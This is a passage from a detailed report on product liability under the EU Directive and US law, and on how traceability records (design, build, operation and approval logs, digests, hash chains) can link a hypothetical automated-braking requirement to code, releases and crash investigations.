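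| Unmodified part, 11(1)(g) | The defect is in a part that the modification did not affect | Baselines before and after the change; the impact analysis | A firm converts the car into a camper van |

The defence that a defect was undiscoverable is often called the development risk defence. In Commission v United Kingdom (1997), a case about the same defence in the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry. Minutes that don't mention rain would therefore not help the carmaker, because engineers have long known that cars take longer to stop on wet roads. Field reports could even hurt it, since under the Directive the defence also depends on what could be discovered while the product remained under the manufacturer's control.

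The component supplier can use the defence about the integrator's instructions. This defence depends on pre-specification traceability, the part that Gotel and Finkelstein found weakest, because the final text of SR-12 is the same whether the carmaker dictated the figure of 1.4 seconds or the supplier proposed it. If the carmaker dictated it, the supplier has a good defence, provided it kept a record of the instruction. If the supplier proposed it and the carmaker merely approved it, the defect is much harder to attribute to the carmaker.

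A company that modifies a product needs a careful impact analysis. The camper van firm can show from its baselines that it never touched `decide_brake`. But if the conversion makes the van so heavy that it needs a longer stopping distance, 1.4 seconds may no longer be enough, and a court could decide that the modification affected the braking system. Boeing's assessors made a comparable mistake when they left out sensors that MCAS depended on but did not change.

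A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Whether this applies to the camper van firm may depend on the carmaker's risk assessment, which the firm has never seen. Where safety rules set no threshold, Article 4 of the Directive treats a modification as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. If the carmaker's assessment already covered camper conversions, the firm might not be liable as a manufacturer, in which case the liability would stay with the carmaker.

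Manufacturers also have a defence for defects that result from complying with the law. To use it, a manufacturer needs a link from the legal rule to the requirement, and has to show that obeying the rule produced the defect. A rule that merely permitted the design would not be enough.

### Why updates weaken the defence of a later defect

The defence that a defect arose after the sale makes sense for a kettle, because the maker has no further contact with it and should not have to pay if someone damages it later. A carmaker that sends software to its cars every few weeks is in a different position, because it can itself introduce a defect years after the sale.

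Article 11(2) of the Directive therefore removes this defence when the defect is due to software, an update, a missing update that was necessary for safety, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates, directly or through somebody else, counts as control. If release 4.3 introduces the mistyped 0.4 two years after the sale, the carmaker cannot avoid liability by proving the car was safe when it left the factory.

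The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products. One of its recitals explains that a manufacturer could also be liable if a lack of security updates makes its product unsafe and causes damage (Prighter, *Recital 31*).

Article 11(2) removes only this defence. A carmaker may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, or that it was outside the carmaker's control because the owner had installed unauthorised software. To prove the latter, the carmaker has to know what software that car was running on the day of the crash, which a baseline for the model as first sold would not establish.

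### Who pays the injured person, and for how long?

The injured person can claim the whole amount from any liable company, and the companies can then dispute among themselves who should bear the cost. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a company's liability is not reduced when someone else also contributed to the damage. If the mistyped threshold and the owner's worn brakes together cause a collision, the carmaker owes the pedestrian full compensation. The articles contain no test of causation, so if either fault alone would have caused the collision, a national court would still have to decide whether each counts as a cause.

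Contracts cannot limit what the injured person receives, but they can affect how the companies later divide the cost. If an integrator has agreed in a contract not to recover its losses from a micro or small software company, Article 12 makes that agreement binding. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, and Germany considered it unnecessary under its existing contract law.

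Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, unless the claimant has already started proceedings. The ten years begin again after a substantial modification. If a carmaker sells the last car of a model in 2034, it could face a claim in 2044 about software from any year in between. It would need to keep the records and the tools to open them.

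### A late start in many countries

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the product liability directive. In August 2026 Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. On 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft. Sweden planned to start late, on 1 January 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

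A delay can leave an injured person without the new presumptions. In Faccini Dori (1994), the Court of Justice held that individuals cannot enforce a directive against a private party if their country has not put it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot always read a disclosure rule or a presumption into an older statute.

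The new laws will also differ on the development risk defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that intend to keep it, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, sometimes with exceptions for particular products. Finland excludes it, as it has long done. A carmaker that can prove from its records that nobody could have found a defect could therefore avoid liability in Sweden but not in Finland.

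### How US law differs

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) distinguishes between manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

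Software does not fit neatly into these categories. The mistyped 0.4 makes the program depart from its intended design, and the link from SR-12 to `decide_brake` would prove it. But every car has the same mistake, which makes it look like a design defect. A claimant would prefer to call it a manufacturing defect to avoid having to propose an alternative design.

For the wet-road threshold, the claimant would probably have to find an alternative design. Suppose the minutes show that one of the carmaker's engineers proposed 1.8 seconds, and that others at the meeting rejected it because the car would brake unnecessarily more often. At 60 km/h, the car would reach that threshold 30 metres from the pedestrian. After the permitted delay, it would have 27.5 metres left and need 23.1 to brake, so it would stop about 4 metres short of the pedestrian. The claimant could therefore use the engineer's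 proposal as the alternative design.

States vary in what the claimant must prove. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the same court held that claimants cannot rely on consumers' expectations when a design is too technical for everyday experience. By contrast, Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer-expectations test in Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015) and did not require claimants to show an alternative design.

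Claimants usually allege negligence as well. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as an inequality. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a wet-road fix costs $3 million and would prevent expected losses of $10 million, the carmaker should have made it. A claimant can start estimating P and L from the ratings in an ISO 26262 hazard analysis.

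Complying with a standard is evidence of care, but not conclusive proof. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios. Statutes can give compliance more weight. Florida's section 768.1256 presumes that a product is not defective if it met the relevant mandatory government safety rules, and presumes that it is defective if it did not. The EU Directive has only the second presumption. A trace link from a regulation to the code would therefore help a carmaker's defense more under the Florida statute than under the Directive.

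Claimants also have wider access to records. In federal courts, under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a claimant needs a plausible complaint but no evidence to begin discovery, when the parties obtain information from each other. Rule 26 lets them request any relevant information that is not legally privileged, as long as the request is proportionate. Rule 30 lets them question witnesses under oath before trial, so an engineer may have to describe a concern about rain that was never written down. It also requires a company to send someone to testify about what the company knows.

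Rule 37(e) applies when electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit is lost because that party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party outright, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

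The EU presumption requires no such intent, but it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A deleted file may not qualify, and the claimant would then have to rely on national rules about destroyed evidence or on the presumption for excessive difficulties. Claimants in both systems have reason to request the data quickly, before a car overwrites it as Tesla's did.

### Do good traces protect the maker?

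Law firms that advise manufacturers tend to treat good records as important. Jones Day recommends stronger documentation, and Reed Smith tells companies to find out where their design, testing and update records are and how fast they can collect and explain them. The advice is reasonable, but no court has yet decided a case under the Directive. Article 19 requires countries to publish final appeal judgments, which should eventually provide better evidence.

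For now, good records in the braking example protect a carmaker whose car worked correctly but could not have stopped in time, and a supplier that followed a bad instruction. They cannot protect the maker of a car with the wrong threshold, because a perfect chain from H-1 to R-31 proves that the car braked when its maker intended, which was too late.

Toyota and Tesla both suffered in court over evidence that was missing or hard to obtain, but their cases are a biased sample for judging whether thorough record-keeping is always the safer policy. If a company avoids a lawsuit because nobody can find out what its engineers knew, there is no verdict to study.

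### Why might a company prefer to write less?

The argument against keeping full records is that they help claimants. If an engineer writes "may not stop in rain; accepted", that note becomes the claimant's best evidence that the company knew about the problem. Without it, the claimant has to pay an expert to find the problem and may never prove that the company knew.

Evidence that a manufacturer knew about a defect can increase the damages it has to pay. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned when another car hit a 1970s Ford Pinto from behind. A jury had awarded $125 million. The court relied on evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous, and that they put off a cheap fix to save money. Without the tests, Ford would probably have had a better defence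 against punitive damages, even though the car would have been just as dangerous.

The strength of this incentive depends on the liability rule. Under pure strict liability, a company pays for a defect whether or not it knew, so it gains less by hiding what it knew. A record of the risk can still help the claimant prove the defect, and can defeat a development risk defence. In the United States, the same record may also prove negligence and allow punitive damages. The EU Directive provides only for compensation, so a company has more reason to worry about its minutes in California than in Germany.

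The Directive presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence, and Rule 37(e) allows severe sanctions when a company deliberately destroys it. Neither rule covers records that the company never made. The Directive's presumption for excessive difficulties might partly cover such cases, if courts accept that missing records make a claim difficult to prove, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. Laws that require particular records, such as the EU AI Act, leave companies less choice about what to record. A court would still have to decide whether a duty to keep records is a safety requirement whose breach triggers the presumption of a defect.

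Several defences need records, but a company can keep those and leave out the others. To prove that a defect came later, a carmaker needs the original baseline and test results, but not a record of an engineer's doubts about rain. A company could rationally document what it built very well and its reasons poorly. In California that would be risky, because under Barker the maker may have to prove that a design's benefits outweighed its risks. The decision to reject the 1.8-second threshold is easier to defend if the minutes include an estimate of how many rear-end collisions the extra braking would cause. If they mention only the cost of customer complaints, the carmaker would be better off without them, at least in court.

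A judge can issue a confidentiality order under Article 9 of the Directive, or under Rule 26 in the United States, to keep trade secrets from competitors. The German industry federation BDI has asked for stronger protection of trade secrets and a restrictive reading of the new rules (Bundestag lobby register, 2026). Jones Day also doubts that the safeguards in Dutch law are sufficient. But even a perfect order lets the claimant use the document in the case, which is what a company with an embarrassing hazard log fears.

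Companies might instead discuss risks through their lawyers. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court held that legal privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A claimant can therefore still ask an engineer whether the car stops in the rain. In many EU countries, privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers, according to Reed Smith. Sending a hazard analysis through the legal department could also keep it from the programmers who need it.

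The law gives some protection to companies that fix a problem after an accident. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect. Similarly, the Directive does not treat a product as defective just because a better version followed. Both rules make it less risky to release version 4.3, but neither covers a warning written before the crash, even though that record has the best chance of preventing it.

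Conflicts of interest between companies may be the most promising check on the incentive to leave decisions unrecorded. The carmaker might prefer that nobody record who chose 1.4 seconds, but the supplier's defence depends on proving that the carmaker did. The supplier therefore has good reason to save the email, and to object in writing if it thinks the figure is unsafe. This works only while the two companies are separate and expect to blame each other, so it doesn't help when a carmaker writes its own braking software.

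## Which records are needed, and how are they kept trustworthy?

An email can show who chose the figure of 1.4 seconds, but after a crash an investigator also needs to know whether the car was running software built to that figure. Finding out requires cross-referenced records from several departments and companies, and a way to detect later changes to them.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish between records from a system, which describe what it did, and records about a system, which describe how people commissioned, built and deployed it. After a crash, the car supplies the records from the system, and the companies supply the records about it. Splitting the companies' records into design, build and decision records is useful because different people usually keep them in different tools.

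A few identifiers can link all these records. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the code. A release manifest lists every file in a release with its digest, and has its own digest.

| Group | Records | Identifier that leads to the next group |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hazards, requirements, reasons for the figures, assumptions, known defects | Requirement and revision: SR-12, revision 3 |
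| Build | Source code, compiler and its settings, list of components, configuration, test results | Digest of the release manifest: 7c1e… |
| Operation | Software in force, inputs, outputs, mode, handovers between driver and software, time | The same digest, copied into every event record |
| Decision | Who approved what, when, and on which evidence | Digests of the test results, which lead back to build and design |

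*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a different list: development and testing, operation, users' behaviour, and auditing. It puts development under one heading, which makes it harder to separate what engineers meant to build from what they built. Its heading for users is a good reminder that the car's log should include what the driver did.

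### What each group has to contain

Design records should include the defects a company already knows about. NASA expects projects to link software requirements to hazards, tests and non-conformances, which are recorded cases of software failing to comply. Without the links to non-conformances, an investigator may find the requirement that the software failed to meet but never learn that a tester had reported the same failure a year earlier.

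Assumptions need a more detailed record than a sentence in the minutes. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest recording an acceptable range for each outside condition that a safety claim depends on. The record would also state who is responsible for the condition, how and how often it is checked, and who is told about planned changes. For SR-12, the range would be a deceleration of at least 6.7 metres per second squared, the car's owner would be responsible, and a garage would check the brakes every year. As Yang and colleagues point out, such an entry doesn't establish that the condition holds, but writing this one would probably lead someone to ask whether a car can decelerate that hard in the rain.

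Build records must cover everything that can change the car's behaviour. Yang and colleagues list the trained model, the code around it, the firmware of the sensors, the calibration, the safety controller and the conditions for which the developers approved the system. Calibration is easy to forget. Many controllers keep their thresholds in a separate settings file, so a technician could change a threshold from 1.4 to 0.4 without touching the source code.

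For operation, Yang and colleagues propose a minimal record of seven fields for every event that matters to safety:

- the time;
- the sensor observation, or a protected reference to it;
- the system's estimate of its surroundings;
- the action that the learned component proposed;
- the action that remained after any safety filter;
- the mode, such as automatic or fallback;
- the exact model, software, firmware, calibration and hardware.

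If a model can give different answers to the same input, these fields may not be enough to replay the event. For such models, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers to store the intermediate calculations needed to reproduce a result, or to justify leaving them out.

Of all these records, companies probably keep decision records least systematically, because approvals often happen in meetings and email. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an imagined bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank has to search experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads for the version that was live and the approvals behind it. The researchers propose recording approvals and waivers in the same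 log as the technical events, along with their reasons and scope.

Yang and colleagues also propose checking that every safety-critical decision has at least one party responsible for the work and exactly one accountable owner. Suppose the braking project has four such decisions: the threshold, the test plan, the release and the response to reports from the road. If the carmaker and the supplier each believe that the other owns the threshold, only three of the four pass, and the score is 0.75. Yang and colleagues would hold the release until the score reached 1. The score measures whether authority is clear, not the quality of the decisions.

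### From a crash back to an approval

Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian, releases the brakes when she steps back, and two seconds later hits a second pedestrian. An investigator could use the records above to work backwards as follows.

1. The event record shows that `decide_brake` proposed full braking, but that the software sent no command to the brakes. The digest of the installed release begins 7c1e.
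2. The manifest with that digest belongs to a release labelled 4.3. Its source files contain `suppress_repeat_brake`, and the log shows another braking request 2.1 seconds earlier, within that function's three-second limit.
3. The manifest names the requirements that the supplier worked from. SR-12, revision 3, makes no exception for repeated requests, and no requirement calls for the function.
4. An approval record authorises the installation of 7c1e. The carmaker's safety manager signed it on 3 June and cited test result R-31.
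5. R-31 names the digest of the software that the testers used. It begins b05a, which is release 4.2.

The safety manager therefore approved one release on evidence about another. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) sets out four conditions for a justified release, and this release meets only one. The deployed artifact must be the one that was evaluated, but the testers used b05a and the car had 7c1e. Everything that determines the system's behaviour, such as source code, settings and model version, must also match, but the source code had changed. The evidence must come from the deployed configuration, but R-31 came from its predecessor. The release meets the fourth condition, because somebody entitled to approve it approved this exact release after the evidence existed. A program can check that order by comparing two timestamps, but Azarang found no delivery platform that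 does so.

The safety manager has to explain the outdated evidence, but it didn't cause this crash. Test T-31 uses only one pedestrian, so release 4.3 would have passed it too. Step 3 is more useful, because there the investigator learns that nobody outside the supplier's team had a reason to review the function.

### Traceability as a requirement on the system

Step 1 succeeds only because somebody designed the software to record a request that it then discarded. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) treats this kind of recording as a requirement on the system itself. Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world describe traceability, derived software requirements from them, and matched these to available tools and procedures.

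Gotel and Finkelstein used traceability to mean following a requirement through development. Kroll also requires it to show how the system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. This means linking records of the system's construction and operation to the decisions behind them, and the result must be understandable.

In the braking example, the carmaker could add requirement SR-14: "Whenever the software requests, changes or discards a braking command, it must record the command before and after, the time, and the digest of the installed release." SR-14 would then need code, a test and an owner like any other requirement. A tester could discover a missing record before the car went on sale.

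Kroll found gaps between what traceability requires and what practitioners' tools could do, and later work on AI suggests those gaps remain. Ojewale et al. (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined 435 audit tools. They concluded that auditors still lacked support for much of their work and the field needed more than evaluation tools. An evaluation tool can measure how often a component misses pedestrians, but an investigator may also need to know who decided that rate was acceptable.

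Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note that tools for managing model training record data, code versions and settings in detail, but often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. This gap may be smaller in aviation, where certification has long required signed approvals. However, Boeing's unexamined revisions of MCAS suggest that signatures alone don't keep the evidence up to date.

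### What makes a record credible?

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, require a log to be sound (the recorded events really happened), complete (it includes every event it should) and tamper-proof (nobody can alter it afterwards). They add that logging must not impair the system, which matters when a braking computer has 150 milliseconds to respond.

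Kacianka and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of deciding what to log with a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase. The owner returns to find the vase broken. The robot's log shows when its bumper touched something, usually every 30 seconds as it crossed the room or every 5 seconds as it turned. A contact after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something unexpected. That could have been the vase, or a cat that took fright and knocked the vase over. The log is sound, but it doesn't record the robot's position. Since designers can't foresee every question, Kacianka and colleagues want manufacturers to be able to extend a log after the sale.

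Cryptography mainly helps with tampering. It can't supply the robot's missing position or correct a faulty sensor.

**Digests and version labels.** A version label such as "4.3" is reliable only if people use it consistently. If the supplier fixes a small mistake, rebuilds the software and keeps the label, two different programs are called 4.3. A content-addressed identifier, such as the digest 7c1e, avoids this problem because it is computed from the files themselves, so it changes when they do.

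Azarang describes a company whose automated release process had approved an AI system based on fourteen pieces of evidence, all with an empty identity field. The only remaining identifier named a place where the software ran, and it was the same for two different releases. In a survey of 47 platforms for building software or deploying AI, Azarang found none that by default records a single digest covering an AI system's model version, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 record numbered versions instead. The survey relies on the platforms' public documentation, so it could have missed undocumented features, and few of these platforms are made for car or aircraft software. The problem still applies to cars, because a car's calibration can change separately from its source code.

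A single digest of everything in a car would be too strict, because each car has its own camera alignment, so its digest would differ too. Azarang's solution is to declare in advance which parts must match and which may differ. The carmaker would require identical code and thresholds and let the alignment vary, but would still have to record each car's alignment, since a badly aligned camera can cause a crash.

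**Signatures.** A digest shows that a file has not changed, but not who approved it. The safety manager can sign the approval with a private key that only the manager should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because the signed text contains the digest 7c1e, nobody can move the signature to another release. The signature proves only that someone used the manager's key. A colleague could have borrowed it, or the manager could have signed without reading R-31.

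Azarang also checked 15 public software projects chosen because they used tools that attest to the origin of their releases. The public records were enough for an outsider to assess only seven. Five of those had the promised link between the check and the exact files released, and two did not.

**Append-only logs.** In an append-only log, people can add entries but not change or remove earlier ones. A hash chain makes violations detectable by including the previous entry's digest in the calculation of each new digest.

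A toy example with three-digit digests shows how. Suppose the supplier runs T-31 on three builds of a later release and gets delays of 122, 161 and 126 milliseconds. The second build fails because the limit is 150. The digest starts at zero, and each new one is calculated by multiplying the previous digest by 31, adding the new result and keeping the last three digits. Somebody then changes 161 to 141 to hide the failure.

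| Entry | Original result | Original digest | Altered result | Recalculated digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | 161 | 943 | 141 | 923 |
| 3 | 126 | 359 | 126 | 739 |

The change affects every later digest, so the log now ends in 739 instead of 359. In this toy version, a forger could restore 359 by also changing the third result to 746. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are 256 bits long, and nobody has published a practical way to find a replacement entry with the same digest.

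If the supplier holds the only copy, it can recalculate the chain and present a consistent log that ends in 739. The chain is useful only if somebody else knows that it used to end in 359. The supplier could send the latest digest to the carmaker every night. The digest would reveal nothing about the tests, but the carmaker could use it to detect later changes to the test records.

transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* describes such a log as an "accurate" history, which goes too far. If the test bench measured 141 milliseconds when the true delay was 161, the chain would preserve the wrong number perfectly.

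A car has many computers, and their clocks can disagree. Suppose the camera computer records that the time to collision fell below 1.4 seconds at 17:42:07.300, and the brake computer records a request at 17:42:07.420. The delay appears to be 120 milliseconds, which is within the limit in SR-12. But if the brake computer's clock is 80 milliseconds behind the camera computer's, the true delay is 200 milliseconds and the software violated SR-12. Engineers can avoid disputes over such delays by synchronising the clocks and recording how large the remaining error could be.

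**Custody and retention.** The Benavides plaintiffs recovered Tesla's collision snapshot from computers that the police had kept for years. An independent custodian needs copies of the most important records, because a digest can't restore a file that the company has deleted. For other records, the custodian can store just a digest, which is enough to prove that a file the company produces later is the original.

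Kacianka and colleagues also recommend comparing internal logs with outside observations, such as surveillance video or witness accounts. A street camera could confirm that there was a second pedestrian even if the car's software never detected one. But outside recordings often don't exist, and people can alter them too.

The records also have to stay readable and verifiable for decades. In the EU, the right to claim for some injuries that are slow to appear expires after 25 years. By then, a company may have replaced the tools that created the records, and a signature method that is secure today may be weak. An archive therefore has to convert old formats, and renew its signatures while the old method is still secure.

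### Measuring whether a trace is complete

Yang and colleagues propose a simple ratio for checking event records before release. The team samples a set of safety-critical events and lists the fields it would need to reconstruct each one. Then:

C = (required fields that are present and pass an integrity check) ÷ (all required fields)

Suppose the braking team stages three events on a test track. The records of the first two need the seven fields listed earlier. The record of the third, in which the driver overrides the software, also needs the pedal positions.

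| Event | Fields required | Fields present and verified | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for one pedestrian | 7 | 7 | None |
| Braking in a crowded street | 7 | 6 | Sensor observation missing |
| Driver overrides the braking | 8 | 7 | Digest does not match the installed release |
| Total | 22 | 20 | |

C is 20 ÷ 22, or about 0.91. This release would have to wait, because Yang and colleagues require C to be exactly 1. They also require a drill in which the team replays an incident within a fixed time.

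*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) tested a decision system called TRACE over 500 decisions. Five records were incomplete because the system ran out of time to write them under high load. That is only 1%, but if a car's computer is busiest when many people are nearby, the incomplete records may be the ones investigators need most.

The ratio measures whether fields are present, not whether their contents are true. Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't measure the quality of an explanation or certainty about causes. With the mistyped threshold of 0.4 seconds, the software could record all its fields correctly and still brake too late. If the camera mistook the pedestrian for a shadow, the field for the car's surroundings would be wrong even though it was filled in and unaltered.

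A team can also raise its score by requiring fewer fields. If it stops requiring sensor observations, 18 of the remaining 19 fields pass, and C rises to 0.95 although the records are no better. The sample can also leave out failures, because the log includes an event only if the software recognises it as critical. A car that never detects a pedestrian may create no record of hitting one. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the required fields and add staged events that the software is likely to miss to the sample.

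### What the law already requires

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, usually in the computer that controls the airbags. In the United States, Part 563 doesn't require cars to have a recorder, but sets the minimum data that one must store. This includes speed, throttle and whether the driver was braking, recorded twice per second for the five seconds before the crash. In December 2024 the US regulator adopted a rule to extend this to ten times per second for 20 seconds. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, and these also record the state of the car's safety systems.

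UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car and allow the driver to look away. It requires a separate data storage system that records each time the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, and each time the driver overrides it. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in force. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, which is usually enough to establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but not whether the software met a limit of 150 milliseconds.

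The EU AI Act has the broadest duties, though only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, changes over the system's life, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For most systems it doesn't specify the fields.
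- Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The minimum retention period for logs under Article 19 is much shorter than the three years an injured person has to sue under the EU's product liability rules. A provider that deletes its logs after seven months may have complied with that article, so the injured person has to ask for them quickly.

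The Act applies to fewer physical products than its general language suggests. Annex I divides the EU's product laws into two lists. Section A covers medical devices, lifts and toys. AI in these products is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Section B covers cars, aircraft and trains. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's articles to Section B products, and that these do not include the articles on documentation and logs.

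*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which takes most industrial robots out of the AI Act's technical duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) still lists machinery among the products covered from 2028, but EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace accidents, quotes the recital that moves it to Section B.

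According to National Law Review, the duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that remain, such as an infusion pump that uses AI to set the dose. They start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. These include some physical systems, such as AI safety components in road traffic control and in the supply of water, gas or electricity.

The amendment also clarified the term "safety component". According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, AI that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as one, provided its failure creates no health or safety risk. The classification therefore depends largely on the maker's own hazard analysis. A maker that treats a function as a convenience, as whoever wrote `suppress_repeat_brake` did, may conclude that it has no duty to log the function.

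*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that automotive rules already require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software, but that there are no equivalent rules for AI agents in robotics. It predicts that such rules will probably come only after an accident. The EU's Machinery Regulation partly fills the gap from 20 January 2027. It requires a log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years. For some machines whose behaviour evolves, it also requires data on safety-related decisions for one year. But both records are only for authorities to check compliance, so they may not help an injured worker who sues.

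None of these rules would clearly have exposed `suppress_repeat_brake`. A European event data recorder might show that automatic braking was on and did not act, but not that one function requested braking and another discarded the request. UN Regulation 157 doesn't apply while a person is driving, and the AI Act's logging duty doesn't apply to cars. The carmaker would have had to record the discarded request voluntarily.

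### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Recording everything is impractical. One uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 frames per second produces about 187 megabytes per second, or 670 gigabytes per hour. Twenty seconds of footage around an event takes less than 4 gigabytes. Compression reduces both figures, but a car with eight cameras still has to store footage selectively, and it can keep only footage of events that its software recognises.

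Staff time also costs money. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a study of 55 practitioners who mostly saw tracing as costly manual work. It adds that a developer can delete a function without any warning from the separate tool that holds its trace links, so a company can pay for links that are already broken. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that moving machinery to Section B would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. The industry association had lobbied for the change, and the figure covers duplicated compliance work in general, so it is weak evidence of what records alone cost.

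Privacy limits what a log may contain. A car's cameras record passers-by, and its position shows where the driver lives. EU law forbids event data recorders from storing anything that could identify the car or its owner, including the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. This protects drivers, but investigators can't use the recorder's data alone to find out which software was installed in the car, so someone has to note which car the recorder came from.

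Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a protected reference to sensor data instead of storing every recording indefinitely. If the log holds only a video's digest, the company can delete the video without breaking the hash chain. An investigator can still use the digest to check whether a surviving copy is genuine, but cannot tell from it what the video showed.

Record-keeping also affects the people whose work is recorded. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resisted record-keeping imposed for accountability. An engineer who knows that every comment will be kept permanently may raise a doubt about rain privately instead of in the meeting. A company might get franker records by logging decisions and objections but not every draft and conversation, although it would lose some evidence.

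Technical measures can partly protect trade secrets. A supplier can deposit the digest of its source code with an independent body without revealing the code. If a court later orders disclosure, an expert can read the code in private and confirm that it matches the digest. Security is harder to reconcile with openness. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an attacker could use access to audit trails to learn how an algorithm works. In the braking example, an attacker would learn from a log of discarded requests that a false pedestrian can disable the brakes for three seconds. The carmaker would have to restrict access to that log, and ought to fix the function as well.

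## How can a requirement be traced into a learned component?

SR-12 specifies what the braking software must do when a pedestrian is close, but the software first has to recognise the pedestrian. Carmakers usually do this with a neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, another program compares the network's answers with the correct ones for many example images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. The network is a learned component because its behaviour comes from data and not from written instructions.

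Suppose the carmaker adds requirement SR-15: "At night, the software must detect at least 99.5% of pedestrians within 40 metres of the car." No line of the network's code concerns night or pedestrians. The programmers wrote only the layers, and the same code could recognise traffic signs if it had different weights.

An engineer can still run the two checks for gaps, but they no longer find much. In the downward check, the engineer links SR-15 to the weights file, which fills the cell even if the carmaker took every training image in daylight. In the upward check, nobody can say which requirement justifies any one weight, and even a small network may have more than seven million of them. A network that has learned to overlook people pushing bicycles is as dangerous as `suppress_repeat_brake`, but it contains no unexplained function for a reviewer to notice. DO-178C's other safeguard, measuring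 how much code the tests execute, doesn't help either, because a single image runs almost every line.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why tracing breaks down at a neural network in terms of DO-178C's low-level requirements, which programmers write code from. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody has managed to specify in that much detail. Anyone who could write low-level requirements for recognising a pedestrian could write the program by hand. They suggest replacing these requirements with the inputs to the training program: the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and the learning configuration (all other settings, including the random seed and the software versions).

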